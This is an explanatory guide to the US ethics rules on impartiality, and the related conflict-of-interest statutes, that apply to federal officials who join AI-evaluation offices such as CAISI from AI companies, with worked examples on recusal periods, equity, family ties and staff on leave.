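# Impartiality Rules for US Officials Who Arrive from AI Companies

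## The two rules and the officials they bind

US executive branch officials must act impartially, and two regulations apply that duty to those who arrive from a private employer. Both are part of the Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch, which the US Office of Government Ethics (OGE) writes and interprets. The covered-relationship rule (5 CFR 2635.502) generally keeps new officials out of contracts, tests, investigations and similar matters involving a former employer for one year after they resign from it. The covered-payment rule (5 CFR 2635.503) does the same for two years if the former employer made certain payments tied to the move. The current wording took effect in August 2024 with OGE's *Modernization Updates to Standards of Ethical Conduct* (2024), which widened the covered-payment rule, among other changes.

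Neither regulation mentions AI, but both are relevant to it because the federal offices that examine AI models want to hire the kind of engineers and scientists that AI companies employ.

### A model test in the first months

Suppose a researcher resigns from an AI lab on March 1, 2027 and starts on April 1 at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. In June a manager asks the researcher to help test the lab's next model before its release.

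Under the covered-relationship rule, a job within the last year gives the researcher a "covered relationship" with the lab. The test of the lab's next product concerns one identified company, so the lab is a party to it. The researcher must then judge whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question their impartiality. The codified text of the rule, the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), includes a similar case. An engineer leaves a job as vice president of an electronics company to join the Federal Aviation Administration. The engineer has cut all financial ties with the company and received no special payment from it, but would still be correct to expect doubts about their impartiality if they helped run a contract on which the company is a subcontractor. The researcher may have held a less senior job, but the product test affects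 the lab at least as directly as a subcontract would.

The researcher should therefore recuse themselves from the test, meaning they take no part in it, until March 1, 2028. An official called the agency designee may authorize them to take part sooner if the designee decides that the government's interest in having them on the test outweighs the concern about appearances.

The covered-payment rule depends on what the lab paid the researcher. It does not apply if the lab paid only a last salary check and the severance that its written plan gives every departing employee. Suppose instead that the lab's executives heard about the CAISI job, voted the researcher a $50,000 parting gift, and paid it on the day the researcher left. The gift is a covered payment because it exceeds $10,000, the lab decided on it after learning of the government job, and no qualifying program provided for it. The researcher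 must then recuse for two years from receipt, until March 1, 2029, which covers the first 23 months of the new job. This recusal applies regardless of what a reasonable person would think. An authorization cannot end it early, but a written waiver can, if it comes from the head of the agency or someone who holds that power by delegation.

For as long as the researcher also kept shares in the lab, a criminal statute would apply in addition to both rules.

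### Party matters and general matters

Most questions under the two rules depend on the kind of work the official is doing. A *party matter*, short for "particular matter involving specific parties", is a contract, agreement, investigation, test or similar proceeding that concerns identified parties. CAISI's agreement with one developer and its test of that developer's model are both party matters.

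A *general matter*, short for "particular matter of general applicability", focuses on a distinct class of people or companies but has no identified parties. A regulation for all frontier AI developers would be one. The Office of Government Ethics illustrates the difference with an Interior Department official who took a covered payment from a coal mine operator. The official may not help decide whether that operator must restore a particular mining site, but may help draft legislation on restoration for all coal mines.

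Some government work is too broad to count as a "particular matter" of either kind, such as when the Internal Revenue Service changes how all taxpayers calculate depreciation. Safety standards for trucks on interstate highways do count, so a particular matter can affect a fairly large class of people. Each rule applies automatically only to party matters, but an official who has doubts about another particular matter can put the question through the same process.

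### CAISI and the other federal AI offices

CAISI does both kinds of work. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards body, and began as the US AI Safety Institute. In autumn 2026 it took a third name, which is also the title of its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change fits an executive order, reported in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), that has the executive branch write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Parts of the web page still use the older abbreviation, CAISI, which remains more familiar.

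Companies submit to CAISI's tests by agreement, and no law requires them to. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and renegotiated versions of earlier ones. By then the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure a model's capabilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Testers can therefore see what a company's unreleased product does without its full safeguards, and their findings can matter a good deal to the company and its competitors.

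Other parts of the job don't involve dealing with a single company. CAISI staff write guidelines on the security of AI systems, help industry draft voluntary standards, and assess international competition. A former lab employee may be able to do more of this work than of the testing, although a given project can include both.

The office receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It had no permanent director when that story appeared on November 8, 2026. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been acting director of the office since July, when Chris Fall resigned after three months. Axios' *Scoop* reported at the time that the Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks. According to MeriTalk, the White House removed Fall's predecessor,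 Collin Burns, on learning of his earlier work for the AI company Anthropic. Raman came to NIST from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering (NIST, 2026).

CAISI's reporting lines are also changing. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In the Associated Press story, former officials say that CAISI staff have been reporting informally to a White House office.

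CAISI develops test methods and runs evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. It also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts who give feedback on the tests. The offices that Kratsios and Cairncross run work on policy, as does the new Super Intelligence Force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that President Trump announced the force days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. According to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026), it has 120 days to analyze AI's risks and opportunities under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

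The same two rules cover executive-branch officials in all of these places, but not congressional staff. For example, the House Science Committee voted in June 2026 to advance a bill that would write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), and the aides who worked on it were subject to House ethics rules instead.

### Who counts as an employee, and who decides

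The Standards bind every "employee" of an executive agency. The term includes *special Government employees*, whom an agency takes on for temporary duties of no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. An outside expert who holds such an appointment and advises CAISI one day a week without pay is an employee on all seven days. A company executive who serves on a federal advisory panel under such an appointment would be too. The two rules cover military officers but not enlisted members of the armed forces, the President or the Vice President.

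The definition also covers certain *detailees*, people on loan from a state or local government or another outside organization under 5 U.S.C. 3371 and the sections after it. That law applies to public bodies, universities and some non-profits, so a commercial AI lab cannot use it directly to lend staff.

Some people may work beside CAISI's testers without meeting either description. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest researcher arrangements and non-profit collaborations alongside ordinary federal hiring. A guest researcher who has no federal appointment and is not on such a loan does not fit the definition. The two rules do not apply to these guests, though NIST can set conditions for them by contract. An ethics official would therefore check the paperwork under which a person arrived before looking at their job title.

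Federal officials who move within the executive branch remain bound by the Standards. After more than 30 days on detail at another agency, they follow any extra ethics regulations of the host agency instead of those of their home agency. The three CAISI officials moving to the White House would therefore keep their obligations about former employers. If the move involves more than an informal reporting line, the person who can release them from those obligations may change.

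That person is the *agency designee*, any employee to whom the agency has delegated the power to make a determination or give an approval under the Standards about another employee. An agency may appoint as many designees as it needs. Agency ethics officials advise, and they cannot authorize anything unless they are also designees. If the question concerns the head of the agency, the head decides in consultation with the agency's chief ethics official. "Agency" here means a whole executive department or independent body, so for CAISI the head is the Secretary of Commerce, not the director of NIST.

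### The criminal statutes alongside

An official can comply with the regulations and still violate one of two related criminal laws. The financial-conflict statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, forbids an official to participate "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that will affect the official's own financial interests or those of certain people and organizations with ties to the official, according to the Office of Government Ethics' summary, *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994). The interests of a spouse, a minor child or a prospective employer with whom the official is negotiating count as the official's own. A single recommendation can amount to substantial participation. The statute expressly covers special Government employees, according to its text in the United States Code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), so part-time status does not exempt an adviser.

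This statute has a different trigger from the two regulations. A past job alone is not enough, because a former employee with no remaining stake in the company gains or loses nothing from the government's decision. When an official does have a stake, the statute covers general matters as well as party matters. An official with shares in an AI lab might have to stay out of work on an industry-wide regulation that would affect the shares' value, even though the covered-relationship rule alone would not require it.

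The Office of Government Ethics gives an example in which the impartiality regulation applies but the financial-conflict statute does not. A Food and Drug Administration employee's spouse takes a salaried job, with no stock, at a company seeking approval for an artificial limb. The approval will not affect the spouse's pay or continued employment, so the statute does not prevent the employee from reviewing the application. The employee still has a covered relationship with the spouse's employer and must go through the impartiality process before reviewing the application.

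An agency designee's authorization does not override the financial-conflict statute, which requires its own waiver or exemption. But an official who complies with a waiver under 18 U.S.C. 208(b) needs no separate authorization under the covered-relationship rule for the same matter. OGE's text has no similar provision for the covered-payment rule.

The salary-supplementation statute, 18 U.S.C. 209, concerns pay, not assignments. Justia gives its heading as "Salary of Government officials and employees payable only by United States". Broadly, a company may not top up an official's government salary, and the official may not accept the money. Special Government employees and officials who serve without pay are exempt. If a former employer makes a covered payment after the official has started government work, ethics officials must also review it under this statute. In OGE's examples, a payment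 received before the official starts raises only the question of recusal.

| Rule or statute | Trigger | Matters covered | Duration | Who may lift the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered-relationship rule, 5 CFR 2635.502 | A covered relationship with a party, or a household member's financial interest, that would lead a reasonable person to question the official's impartiality | Party matters | One year from resignation for a former employer; for other ties, while they last | Agency designee, by authorization |
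| Covered-payment rule, 5 CFR 2635.503 | A covered payment from a former employer | Party matters in which that employer is, or represents, a party | Two years from receipt | Head of the agency or a delegate, by written waiver; the President or a delegate if the head received the payment |
| Financial-conflict statute, 18 U.S.C. 208 | A personal or imputed financial interest that the matter would directly and predictably affect | Party matters and general matters | While the interest lasts | Appointing official or a delegate, by written waiver; OGE, by general exemption |
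| Salary-supplementation statute, 18 U.S.C. 209 | Outside pay for federal work | None; it restricts pay | While the official holds the federal job | Nobody by individual waiver; the statute has its own exceptions |

An official who breaches either regulation faces discipline, not prosecution. The employing agency is responsible for acting and can reprimand, suspend, demote or remove the official, or take a corrective step such as changing the official's assignment. OGE's director can order corrective action and recommend discipline. Breaching the statutes is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison if willful, though charges are uncommon. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page from TRAC, a research group that compiles federal enforcement records, lists two prosecutions under the financial-conflict statute in fiscal year 2026.

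The difference also affects how far an official can rely on advice. Someone who tells an agency ethics official all the relevant facts and follows the advice in good faith will not face discipline under the Standards if the advice proves wrong. Under the criminal statutes, prosecutors may take such reliance into account, but it does not guarantee protection from prosecution. The conversation is not privileged, and ethics officials must report any information they receive about a federal crime.

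Outsiders cannot enforce the regulations in court. A company that believed a rival's former employee had improperly taken part in testing its model could complain to the Commerce Department or OGE, but a breach of the Standards would not in itself give the company grounds to sue.

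## Identifying covered relationships: former employers, family and colleagues

When someone joins the government from an AI lab, an ethics official first lists the person's ties to people and organizations outside government. Five kinds of tie create a covered relationship under 5 CFR 2635.502(b)(1). None of them requires recusal by itself, but the official must consider recusal whenever the other person or organization is a party to a matter or represents a party.

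| Covered relationship with | Example for an engineer at CAISI | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with whom the official has or seeks a business, contractual or other financial relationship, apart from routine consumer transactions | The engineer is negotiating to sell a small software company to an AI lab | While the dealings last |
| A member of the official's household, or a relative with whom the official has a close personal relationship | The engineer's sister, a lawyer, represents a lab in its talks with CAISI about a test | While the person lives in the household or the closeness lasts |
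| Anyone for whom the official's spouse, parent or child works or seeks to work, to the official's knowledge | The engineer's father labels training data for a lab as a contractor | While the work or the application lasts |
| Anyone for whom the official worked within the last year | The engineer left a research job at a lab in March | One year |
| An organization in which the official is an active participant | The engineer chairs a committee of a non-profit that wants a research agreement with CAISI | While the active role lasts |

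The first kind excludes ordinary purchases, so an official who pays $20 a month for a chatbot has no covered relationship with the company that runs it. In an example from the Office of Government Ethics, a General Services Administration employee has offered to buy a restaurant from a local developer, who then bids to lease office space to the government. The employee would be right to expect doubts about their impartiality if they evaluated either the developer's bid or a competitor's. Likewise, if CAISI held a competition for a contract, the CAISI engineer in the table should stay away from rival bids as well as the lab's own.

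Bonuses that a former employer still owes an official, and similar financial ties, also belong to the first kind and can extend a covered relationship beyond a year. An official who applies for a job at a lab does not form this kind of relationship by applying, but has to follow a separate part of the Standards on seeking employment.

### Former employers and the one-year clock

Federal conflict-of-interest rules mostly concern an official's existing assets and relationships, as the Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government* explains, and only a few concern earlier jobs. The fourth kind of covered relationship arises from past service as an officer, director, trustee, general partner, agent, attorney, consultant, contractor or employee. The regulation sets no minimum length of service, rank or pay. Someone who spent two weeks as a contractor trying to make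 a lab's model misbehave has a covered relationship with the lab, as does a lawyer who advised it from an outside firm.

A consultant may have had one AI lab as a client while colleagues at the same firm served three others. In its 2024 rulemaking, the Office of Government Ethics considered this situation under the covered-payment rule, which has a note listing agents, attorneys, consultants and contractors in almost the same words as the covered-relationship rule. It confirmed that "former clients" are those for whom the employee personally provided services. On that reading, the consultant's covered relationships would include the firm and the one lab, but not the colleagues' clients.

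The rule on former employers also covers non-profits and foreign, state and local governments, which the Standards include in their definition of "person". A scientist who moves to CAISI from Britain's AI Security Institute therefore has a covered relationship with the British government for a year, and would have to consider recusal from an agreement between the two institutes. Federal agencies are not "persons" when they act officially, so a move from the Energy Department to CAISI creates no covered relationship with the department.

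The one-year recusal period starts when the official leaves the old job, not when they enter government. Before 2024, readers had to infer this from the definition of a covered relationship. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) then added a sentence that sets the recusal at one year after "the date of the employee's resignation from the position", which it described as a clarification, not a change. Resignation here should mean the last day of employment, because the definition applies if the official "served" the employer within the last year, and OGE's guidance for ethics officials, *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024), counts from "separation". For a researcher who gives notice on February 1 and stays on the payroll until March 1, the year therefore starts on March 1.

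Time off between jobs uses up the year. The cases below follow a researcher with no remaining financial tie to any lab.

| Work before government | Government start date | Recusal ends | Recusal left at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves Lab B on March 1, 2027 | April 1, 2027 | March 1, 2028 | 11 months |
| Leaves Lab B on March 1, 2027, then takes six months off | September 1, 2027 | March 1, 2028 | 6 months |
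| Leaves Lab B on March 1, 2027, then spends over a year at a university | April 3, 2028 | March 1, 2028, for Lab B | None for Lab B |
| Leaves Lab A on September 30, 2026, then works at Lab B until March 1, 2027 | April 1, 2027 | September 30, 2027, for Lab A; March 1, 2028, for Lab B | 6 months for Lab A; 11 months for Lab B |
| Leaves Lab A on September 30, 2026, but consults for it until December 31, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | December 31, 2027 | 9 months |

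The recusal period runs separately for each former employer. The researcher who worked at two labs in turn could help test Lab A's model from October 2027 while still staying out of Lab B's tests. In the third case, the relevant former employer is the university, and the researcher would have to consider recusal if the university applied to CAISI for funding. In the last case, three months of occasional consulting for the old team would keep the researcher out of Lab A's tests for three months longer, because a consultant's service counts the same way as an employee's.

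### Labs inside larger companies, and their investors

Several leading AI labs belong to larger companies or have taken money from them, so an ethics official also needs to know which companies count as the "former employer". Under the definition of "person", a corporation includes the subsidiaries it controls. The Office of Government Ethics counts ownership of at least half of a subsidiary's voting securities as control.

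A sales engineer who leaves a cloud-computing company that wholly owns an AI lab has a covered relationship with the lab, even without having worked there, because the lab counts as part of the company for this purpose. For a year after leaving, the engineer must consider recusal from the lab's tests. How little the engineer had to do with the lab would affect what a reasonable person would think about the engineer's impartiality.

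The opposite case is less clear. Suppose a researcher leaves the lab itself, and CAISI then negotiates a contract with the parent company for computing power. The definition covers a corporation's subsidiaries but not its parent or sister companies. Read literally, it counts only the lab, not the parent, as the researcher's former employer.

A cautious ethics official would also check for ties to the parent company. Many labs are divisions rather than separate corporations, in which case the researcher worked for the parent. Staff of a subsidiary may hold stock or unvested awards in the parent, which create a separate tie. If the researcher has neither, the catch-all provision described below still allows them to raise the question. The employment contract and the stock plan will usually show which case applies.

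Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all taken minority stakes in AI labs. A lab is not part of a company that owns 30 percent of its voting shares, because the threshold is 50 percent. The rule therefore does not stop a former employee of the investor from helping to test the lab's model, or a former employee of the lab from working on a contract with the investor. But if the investor placed an employee on the lab's board, the lab is also that person's former employer, because they served it as a director. An official who still owns the investor's stock must also check the financial-conflict statute, which has no 50 percent threshold.

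The threshold is based on voting shares, so an investor could supply most of a lab's capital in exchange for non-voting shares and stay below it. The wording leaves some doubt about a foundation that appoints a lab's directors but holds only a quarter of its voting shares. Owning half the votes is enough for control, but the definition does not require it. Since the foundation in effect runs the lab, it is safer to treat the two as one entity.

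OGE has published little guidance on cases like these. In the same rulemaking, an agency asked for an example of how the financial-conflict statute applies to parent companies, affiliates and subsidiaries. OGE refused because it feared readers would misapply the example, and suggested that a legal advisory would suit such guidance better.

### Staff on leave from their company

The one-year clock runs from an official's resignation, but some people now enter government without resigning. The main route is the US Tech Force, a program to recruit technologists for temporary federal jobs. The Office of Personnel Management's *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Implement President Trump's Vision* lists Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the first corporate partners, and the Commerce Department among the agencies that will receive recruits. Most places are for early-career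 engineers, who work under managers from industry. *OPM Expands US Tech Force With New Industry Partnerships* adds further partners, including Scale AI, that will nominate their own employees for temporary service.

Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), describes the arrangement as a "temporary leave" from a private employer combined with a term appointment in government (Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*). The Justice Department's legal opinion on the program's stock awards, *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026), describes the leave as unpaid and lasting one to two years. In the case that OPM put to the department, the employee "has not fully separated" from the company and formally still works there. According to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), OPM expected the opinion to matter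 mainly for the 100 or more managers it was recruiting from partner companies.

The financial-conflict statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, applies to officials who still hold a position at an AI company. If an official serves an organization as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee, the statute treats the organization's financial interests as the official's own. The Office of Government Ethics applies this to paid and unpaid positions at both companies and non-profits. An engineer on unpaid leave from an AI lab who works at CAISI must therefore stay out of every particular matter that would directly and predictably affect the lab's finances, unless they have a waiver under section 208(b) or an exemption applies.

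The engineer on leave can do less than a colleague who resigned. Both must consider whether they can take part in a test of the lab's model. A colleague who kept no stock may help write a standard for all frontier developers, since that is a general matter, but the engineer on leave may not if the standard would directly and predictably affect the lab's costs or revenue. The engineer's restriction lasts for the whole leave, even if that is two years, because the one-year period begins only on the day the engineer resigns from the lab, which could be halfway through the government job.

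How well this works in the Tech Force depends on assignments that OPM had not described in detail when the opinion appeared. OPM asked the Justice Department to assume that recruits would recuse from any matter affecting their company, and that they would work on discrete technology projects at grade GS-14, outside policymaking posts. The department did not itself find that recruits would avoid conflicts. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW that the risk came from the financial-conflict statute. He doubted that people who advise agencies on AI while holding AI stock could easily recuse, and said the Bush White House would have refused such an arrangement.

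According to Fortune (2026), Kupor has said that OPM would not put a former private-sector employee in a position to make a procurement decision. The statute requires more than this one safeguard. An employee on leave from a lab could affect the lab's finances without signing a contract, by writing the technical requirements for one or by testing the lab's product.

In the opinion, the Justice Department also suggested that it could be a useful precaution for a company with an unusually strong relationship with an agency not to grant leave for work there, though it did not think the law required this. The suggestion seems apt for CAISI, a small office whose main testing partners are a handful of labs. A lab employee on leave there would have to avoid a good part of its work.

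### Executives in part-time and reserve posts

Other officials keep their company job and serve the government a few days at a time. In June 2025 the Army created Detachment 201, which *Army Launches Detachment 201* (U.S. Army, 2025) describes as an effort to recruit senior technology executives as part-time senior advisors in the Army Reserve. The first four members included Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, and Meta's, Andrew Bosworth (U.S. Army, 2026), as well as Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. The Next Web reported that the Army added three more members in June 2026, including Cloudflare's chief technology officer.

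All of them entered as lieutenant colonels, so the impartiality rules apply to them because of their rank. The financial-conflict statute also applies because of their company posts. When Bosworth advises the Army, the statute treats Meta's financial interests as his own, so he may not take part as an officer in deciding whether to buy Meta's products, however few days he serves.

The Army's public statements leave some uncertainty about how it handles this. It told Breaking Defense (2025) that it would try to ensure there was no conflict between the executives and the companies they still work for. Two weeks after the ceremony, Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the four would not recuse from business dealings with the Defense Department. That could refer to their work as Army officers or to their work for their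 companies. The financial-conflict statute restricts what an executive does as an Army officer. It does not by itself stop the same person from working on defense sales at their company, although two other criminal laws, 18 U.S.C. 203 and 205, restrict officials who represent outside parties before the government, with narrower limits for some part-time officials. The reported statement is therefore compatible with the financial-conflict statute if the executives meant only that they would carry on with their company jobs, but not if they meant that they would advise the Army on purchases from their own companies.

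The impartiality rule covers consultants, while the statute lists only officers, directors, trustees, general partners and employees. Suppose a special Government employee at CAISI spends the rest of the week as an outside consultant to a lab, for a fixed fee and without stock. The statute does not automatically treat the lab's interests as the consultant's own. Under the impartiality rule, however, the consultant has a covered relationship with the lab, through both the current contract and service within the last year, and must consider recusal when the lab is a party.

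### Spouses, parents and children

AI researchers often marry, live with or are related to other people in the industry. If an official's spouse, parent or child works for a lab in any of the roles listed for former employers, the official has a covered relationship with the lab itself. The same applies once the official knows that the relative is seeking a job there. The Office of Government Ethics notes that a spouse who only volunteers for an organization does not create this tie, even if the spouse is very active in it.

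Until August 2024, the rule covered a child's employer only if the child was "dependent." That left out most children old enough to have a career, and the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) deleted the word. One commenter supported the change, arguing that independent children are more likely than minors or students to have business ties that matter. A federal agency objected that dependent children are the greater concern because they and their parents share finances. OGE replied that the rule had never depended on an effect on the official's own finances and that it already covered a parent's employer regardless of dependency.

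The change covers more relationships, but a covered relationship does not always lead to recusal. OGE rewrote one of its new examples to illustrate this with an adult child. In it, a Defense Department employee who tests avionics made by a large Air Force contractor learns that their adult child has taken a staff job in the contractor's human resources division. The employee has a covered relationship with the contractor but could still justifiably conclude that a reasonable person would not doubt their impartiality, because the child's work has nothing to do with the avionics.

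In another of OGE's examples, a Bureau of Land Management employee is studying pollution on a piece of public land and will rely on a contractor's groundwater report. The employee's parent takes a job with the contractor and will sign and submit that report. Unlike in the previous example, the employee would be right to expect doubts about their impartiality if they continued with the study.

Most cases at an AI lab fall between these two examples. A CAISI tester whose daughter recruits staff for a lab is close to the first. If the daughter wrote the safety documentation for the model under test, the tester would be close to the second. The case is harder to classify if she trains a different model at the same lab. Her work would be more closely connected to the test at a lab with a few hundred staff and one main product than at a defense contractor with many divisions. The tester should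 ask an ethics official about that case.

Siblings and unmarried partners are not on the list of relatives whose employers are covered. An official who is close to a sister may have a covered relationship with her, but her job at a lab does not create one with the lab. The relationship with her matters if she is a party or represents one, for example as the lab's lawyer.

An official must also consider recusal from a party matter that would probably have a direct and predictable effect on the finances of anyone who shares the official's home, relative or not. Suppose a tester at CAISI shares an apartment with an engineer who owns stock in a lab. If a test could delay the release of the lab's next model and lower the value of the stock, the tester would have to consider recusal, even though the housemate is not a party to the test. An adult child who lives at home and owns lab stock would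 raise the same question.

### Friends, co-authors and former managers

Friendship, joint authorship of a paper and having once worked for someone are not covered relationships. The rule deals with them through a catch-all in 2635.502(a)(3), under which officials who are concerned that other circumstances would raise a question about their impartiality should use the same process to decide whether to take part.

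The Office of Government Ethics illustrates the catch-all with a Defense Department employee who leads the office testing a new jet engine. The employee's lifelong best friend runs the engine maker's aviation division and is responsible for promoting the engine. The employee has no covered relationship with the friend or the company, but could justifiably conclude that a reasonable person would question their impartiality if they kept working on the engine.

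The example is strong because the friendship is lifelong and the friend is personally responsible for the product. A CAISI tester whose best friend leads the team that built the model under test is in much the same position. Few professional ties are as strong. AI papers can have dozens of authors, so having once co-authored a paper with someone at a lab is weak evidence of loyalty. There is more reason to ask about a co-author who is still writing with the official, or who supervised the official's doctorate and still writes their references. If the two also share a book contract or own a company together, they have a financial relationship and the catch-all is unnecessary.

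How the rules treat a former manager depends on where the manager works now. If the manager is still at the lab that the official left less than a year ago, the official already has to consider recusal because of the lab. If the manager has moved to a rival lab, the official has no covered relationship with the rival, and only the catch-all applies. The catch-all would also suit an official who left a lab more than a year ago if CAISI receives a model that they helped to train, because they would be evaluating their own work even though the covered relationship has ended.

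Hostility toward a party, like friendship, can raise a question about an official's impartiality. During the 2024 revision, someone asked the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) for an example about an official who had previously been in litigation with a party. OGE declined because the situation was so specific, and referred to the general guidance on the catch-all. An official who had sued a lab over their dismissal would have good reason to use the catch-all before testing the lab's model.

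The catch-all relies heavily on officials to raise their own ties. An agency designee may decide on their own initiative whether a covered relationship, or a household member's financial interest, raises an appearance problem, but the text does not expressly give designees that power over friendships and other ties under the catch-all. A manager who knows about such a tie can fill some of this gap through ordinary control over assignments. The Office of Government Ethics added a note to the Standards as a reminder that a supervisor may decide not to give someone certain work even if the impartiality rules raise no concern.

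### Membership of research and advocacy groups

Many people in AI policy belong to research institutes, professional societies or campaign groups. An official has a covered relationship with such an organization only if they are an *active participant* in it, which usually means holding office in it, chairing a committee or subcommittee, speaking for it or helping to direct its activities. Spending significant time promoting its specific programs, including coordinating its fundraising, also points to active participation. Paying dues, giving money or asking others to give is not enough in itself. Active participation in a political party does not create a covered relationship.

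OGE gives the example of an Internal Revenue Service employee who chairs the annual fundraising drive of a group they belong to, which restores a historic railroad station. The employee would be right to expect doubts about their impartiality if they helped decide whether the group qualifies for tax exemption. A CAISI employee who runs the annual conference of an AI safety non-profit would have a similar problem if the non-profit applied to work with CAISI, but an employee who only pays dues and attends the conference would not.

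Belonging to the same group does not give two people a covered relationship with each other. If a tester and a lab's head of safety both sit on the board of a research institute, the tester's covered relationship is with the institute, which is not a party to the lab's test. If the two had become close through the board, the tester would have to use the catch-all provision.

Leaving an organization does not always end the covered relationship immediately. A volunteer who stops organizing events is no longer an active participant, but a director who steps down still has a covered relationship with the organization for one year, under the rule for former employers.

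A note at the end of the regulation bars reading it to mean that employees should stay out of a matter because of their "political, religious, or moral views". An official who thinks labs should stop training more powerful models may therefore test those models, as may one who thinks the government should leave the labs alone. The note also applies to an official who used to speak for a group that wanted a lab shut down. The active-participant test concerns their role in the group and matters to which the group is a party, and agreeing with the group is not a ground for recusal.

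## Equity, bonuses and deferred pay that outlast the job

The one-year period applies only to the covered relationship that comes from having worked for a company. If the company still owes a former employee money, the debt creates a separate covered relationship with no fixed length, because it is a continuing financial relationship. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) advises agencies that an official has a covered relationship with a former employer for as long as a bonus or severance payment is outstanding. Under a deferred compensation plan, which pays part of an employee's earnings in later years, the relationship lasts until the final payment.

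If a researcher leaves a lab on March 1, 2027, and is due a $60,000 retention bonus on March 1, 2029, the tie from the job ends on March 1, 2028, but the tie from the bonus lasts a year longer. A researcher who counted only from the resignation date and started testing the lab's models in spring 2028 would be starting about a year too early.

An ethics official needs to know how the company calculates the payment as well as when it is due. If the amount depends on the company's success, the financial-conflict statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars the person owed it from much more government work than if the sum is already fixed.

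### Fixed sums and shares of profit

If the lab fixed the $60,000 before the researcher left, its later profits don't change the amount. According to the Office of Government Ethics, the statute then normally bars a former employee only from particular matters that would affect the company's "ability or willingness" to pay. If the bonus instead varies with the lab's overall profitability, any matter that directly and predictably affects the lab's finances could change it, so the researcher must stay out of all such matters until the lab settles the amount. The same distinction applies to severance.

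OGE's guide doesn't define "ability or willingness", but its treatment of company pensions suggests that a company's ability to pay will rarely be in doubt. Most government matters are unlikely to affect an employer's support for its pension plan unless they threaten the company's existence. No single model test would threaten Microsoft's existence. A start-up that earns most of its revenue from one Defense Department contract might not survive losing it, so a former employee who is still owed a fixed bonus should stay out of deciding whether to renew it.

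A lab's willingness to pay depends more on the terms of the debt. A government inquiry into how a lab pays departing staff could lead the lab to withhold a bonus. The ethics official should also check whether the terms let the lab cancel the bonus at will. If they do, a tester who reports an embarrassing flaw in the lab's model has some reason to worry about losing the bonus, and it is harder to argue that the test could not affect the lab's willingness to pay.

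The impartiality rule can require recusal even when the statute does not. A routine test of the lab's model would not endanger the $60,000, so the statute would let the researcher take part. But the lab is a party to the test and owes the researcher money, so the researcher still has to consider recusal. For unpaid bonuses, the guide goes directly from the covered relationship to recusal or authorization, without repeating the regulation's question about what a reasonable person would think. It does repeat that question for pensions, and adds that most officials with a pension from a former employer will not need to recuse unless a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. OGE seems to expect that an unpaid bonus will usually raise such doubts and that an ordinary pension usually will not.

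The conflicts that deferred compensation creates depend on how the plan pays. A plan that owes fixed cash works like a fixed bonus. If a plan will pay in shares or other assets, or earns its income from them, the official must also consider conflicts from those assets. If the payment follows an index of one sector, such as energy, or of a few companies, the official may have to stay out of matters affecting those companies. An index of AI developers would raise this problem for nearly everyone at CAISI. The S&P 500 generally would not, because a matter affecting one of its members is unlikely to have a direct and predictable effect on the whole index.

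The treatment of a 401(k) retirement account depends on what it holds. Many accounts consist of diversified mutual funds, which OGE exempts from the statute, but some plans let employees buy the employer's stock, and employees who hold that stock have a financial interest in the company. The rules treat a contribution the employer still owes to the account like a bonus, so it matters whether the amount is fixed or depends on profits.

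Under the statute, a spouse's financial interests count as the official's own. So if a CAISI tester's spouse works at a lab and receives a bonus tied directly to its profits, the tester must avoid any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect the lab's finances.

### Shares, options and restricted stock units

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity. A stock option is a right to buy shares at a set price. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a company's promise to deliver shares once stated conditions are met. Both usually vest in stages, meaning the employee gradually gains the right to keep them after leaving.

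According to the Office of Government Ethics, an option or RSU creates a potential conflict as soon as the employee receives it, even if it has not vested and the employee could still lose it. The same is true of restricted stock and of phantom stock, which pays cash linked to the value of shares. An employee stock purchase plan creates a potential conflict once the employee enrolls.

Unvested equity stops creating a conflict once it is forfeited, as when a researcher resigns with 300 unvested RSUs and the lab's plan cancels them on departure. If the plan lets the researcher keep them, all 300 count toward a conflict from the first day in government.

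At private companies, a restricted stock unit (RSU) may require both a period of service and a later event, such as the company's sale or stock-market listing. A former employee who has met the service condition can leave with RSUs but own no shares for years. During that time, they have nothing to sell but still have a financial interest in the company.

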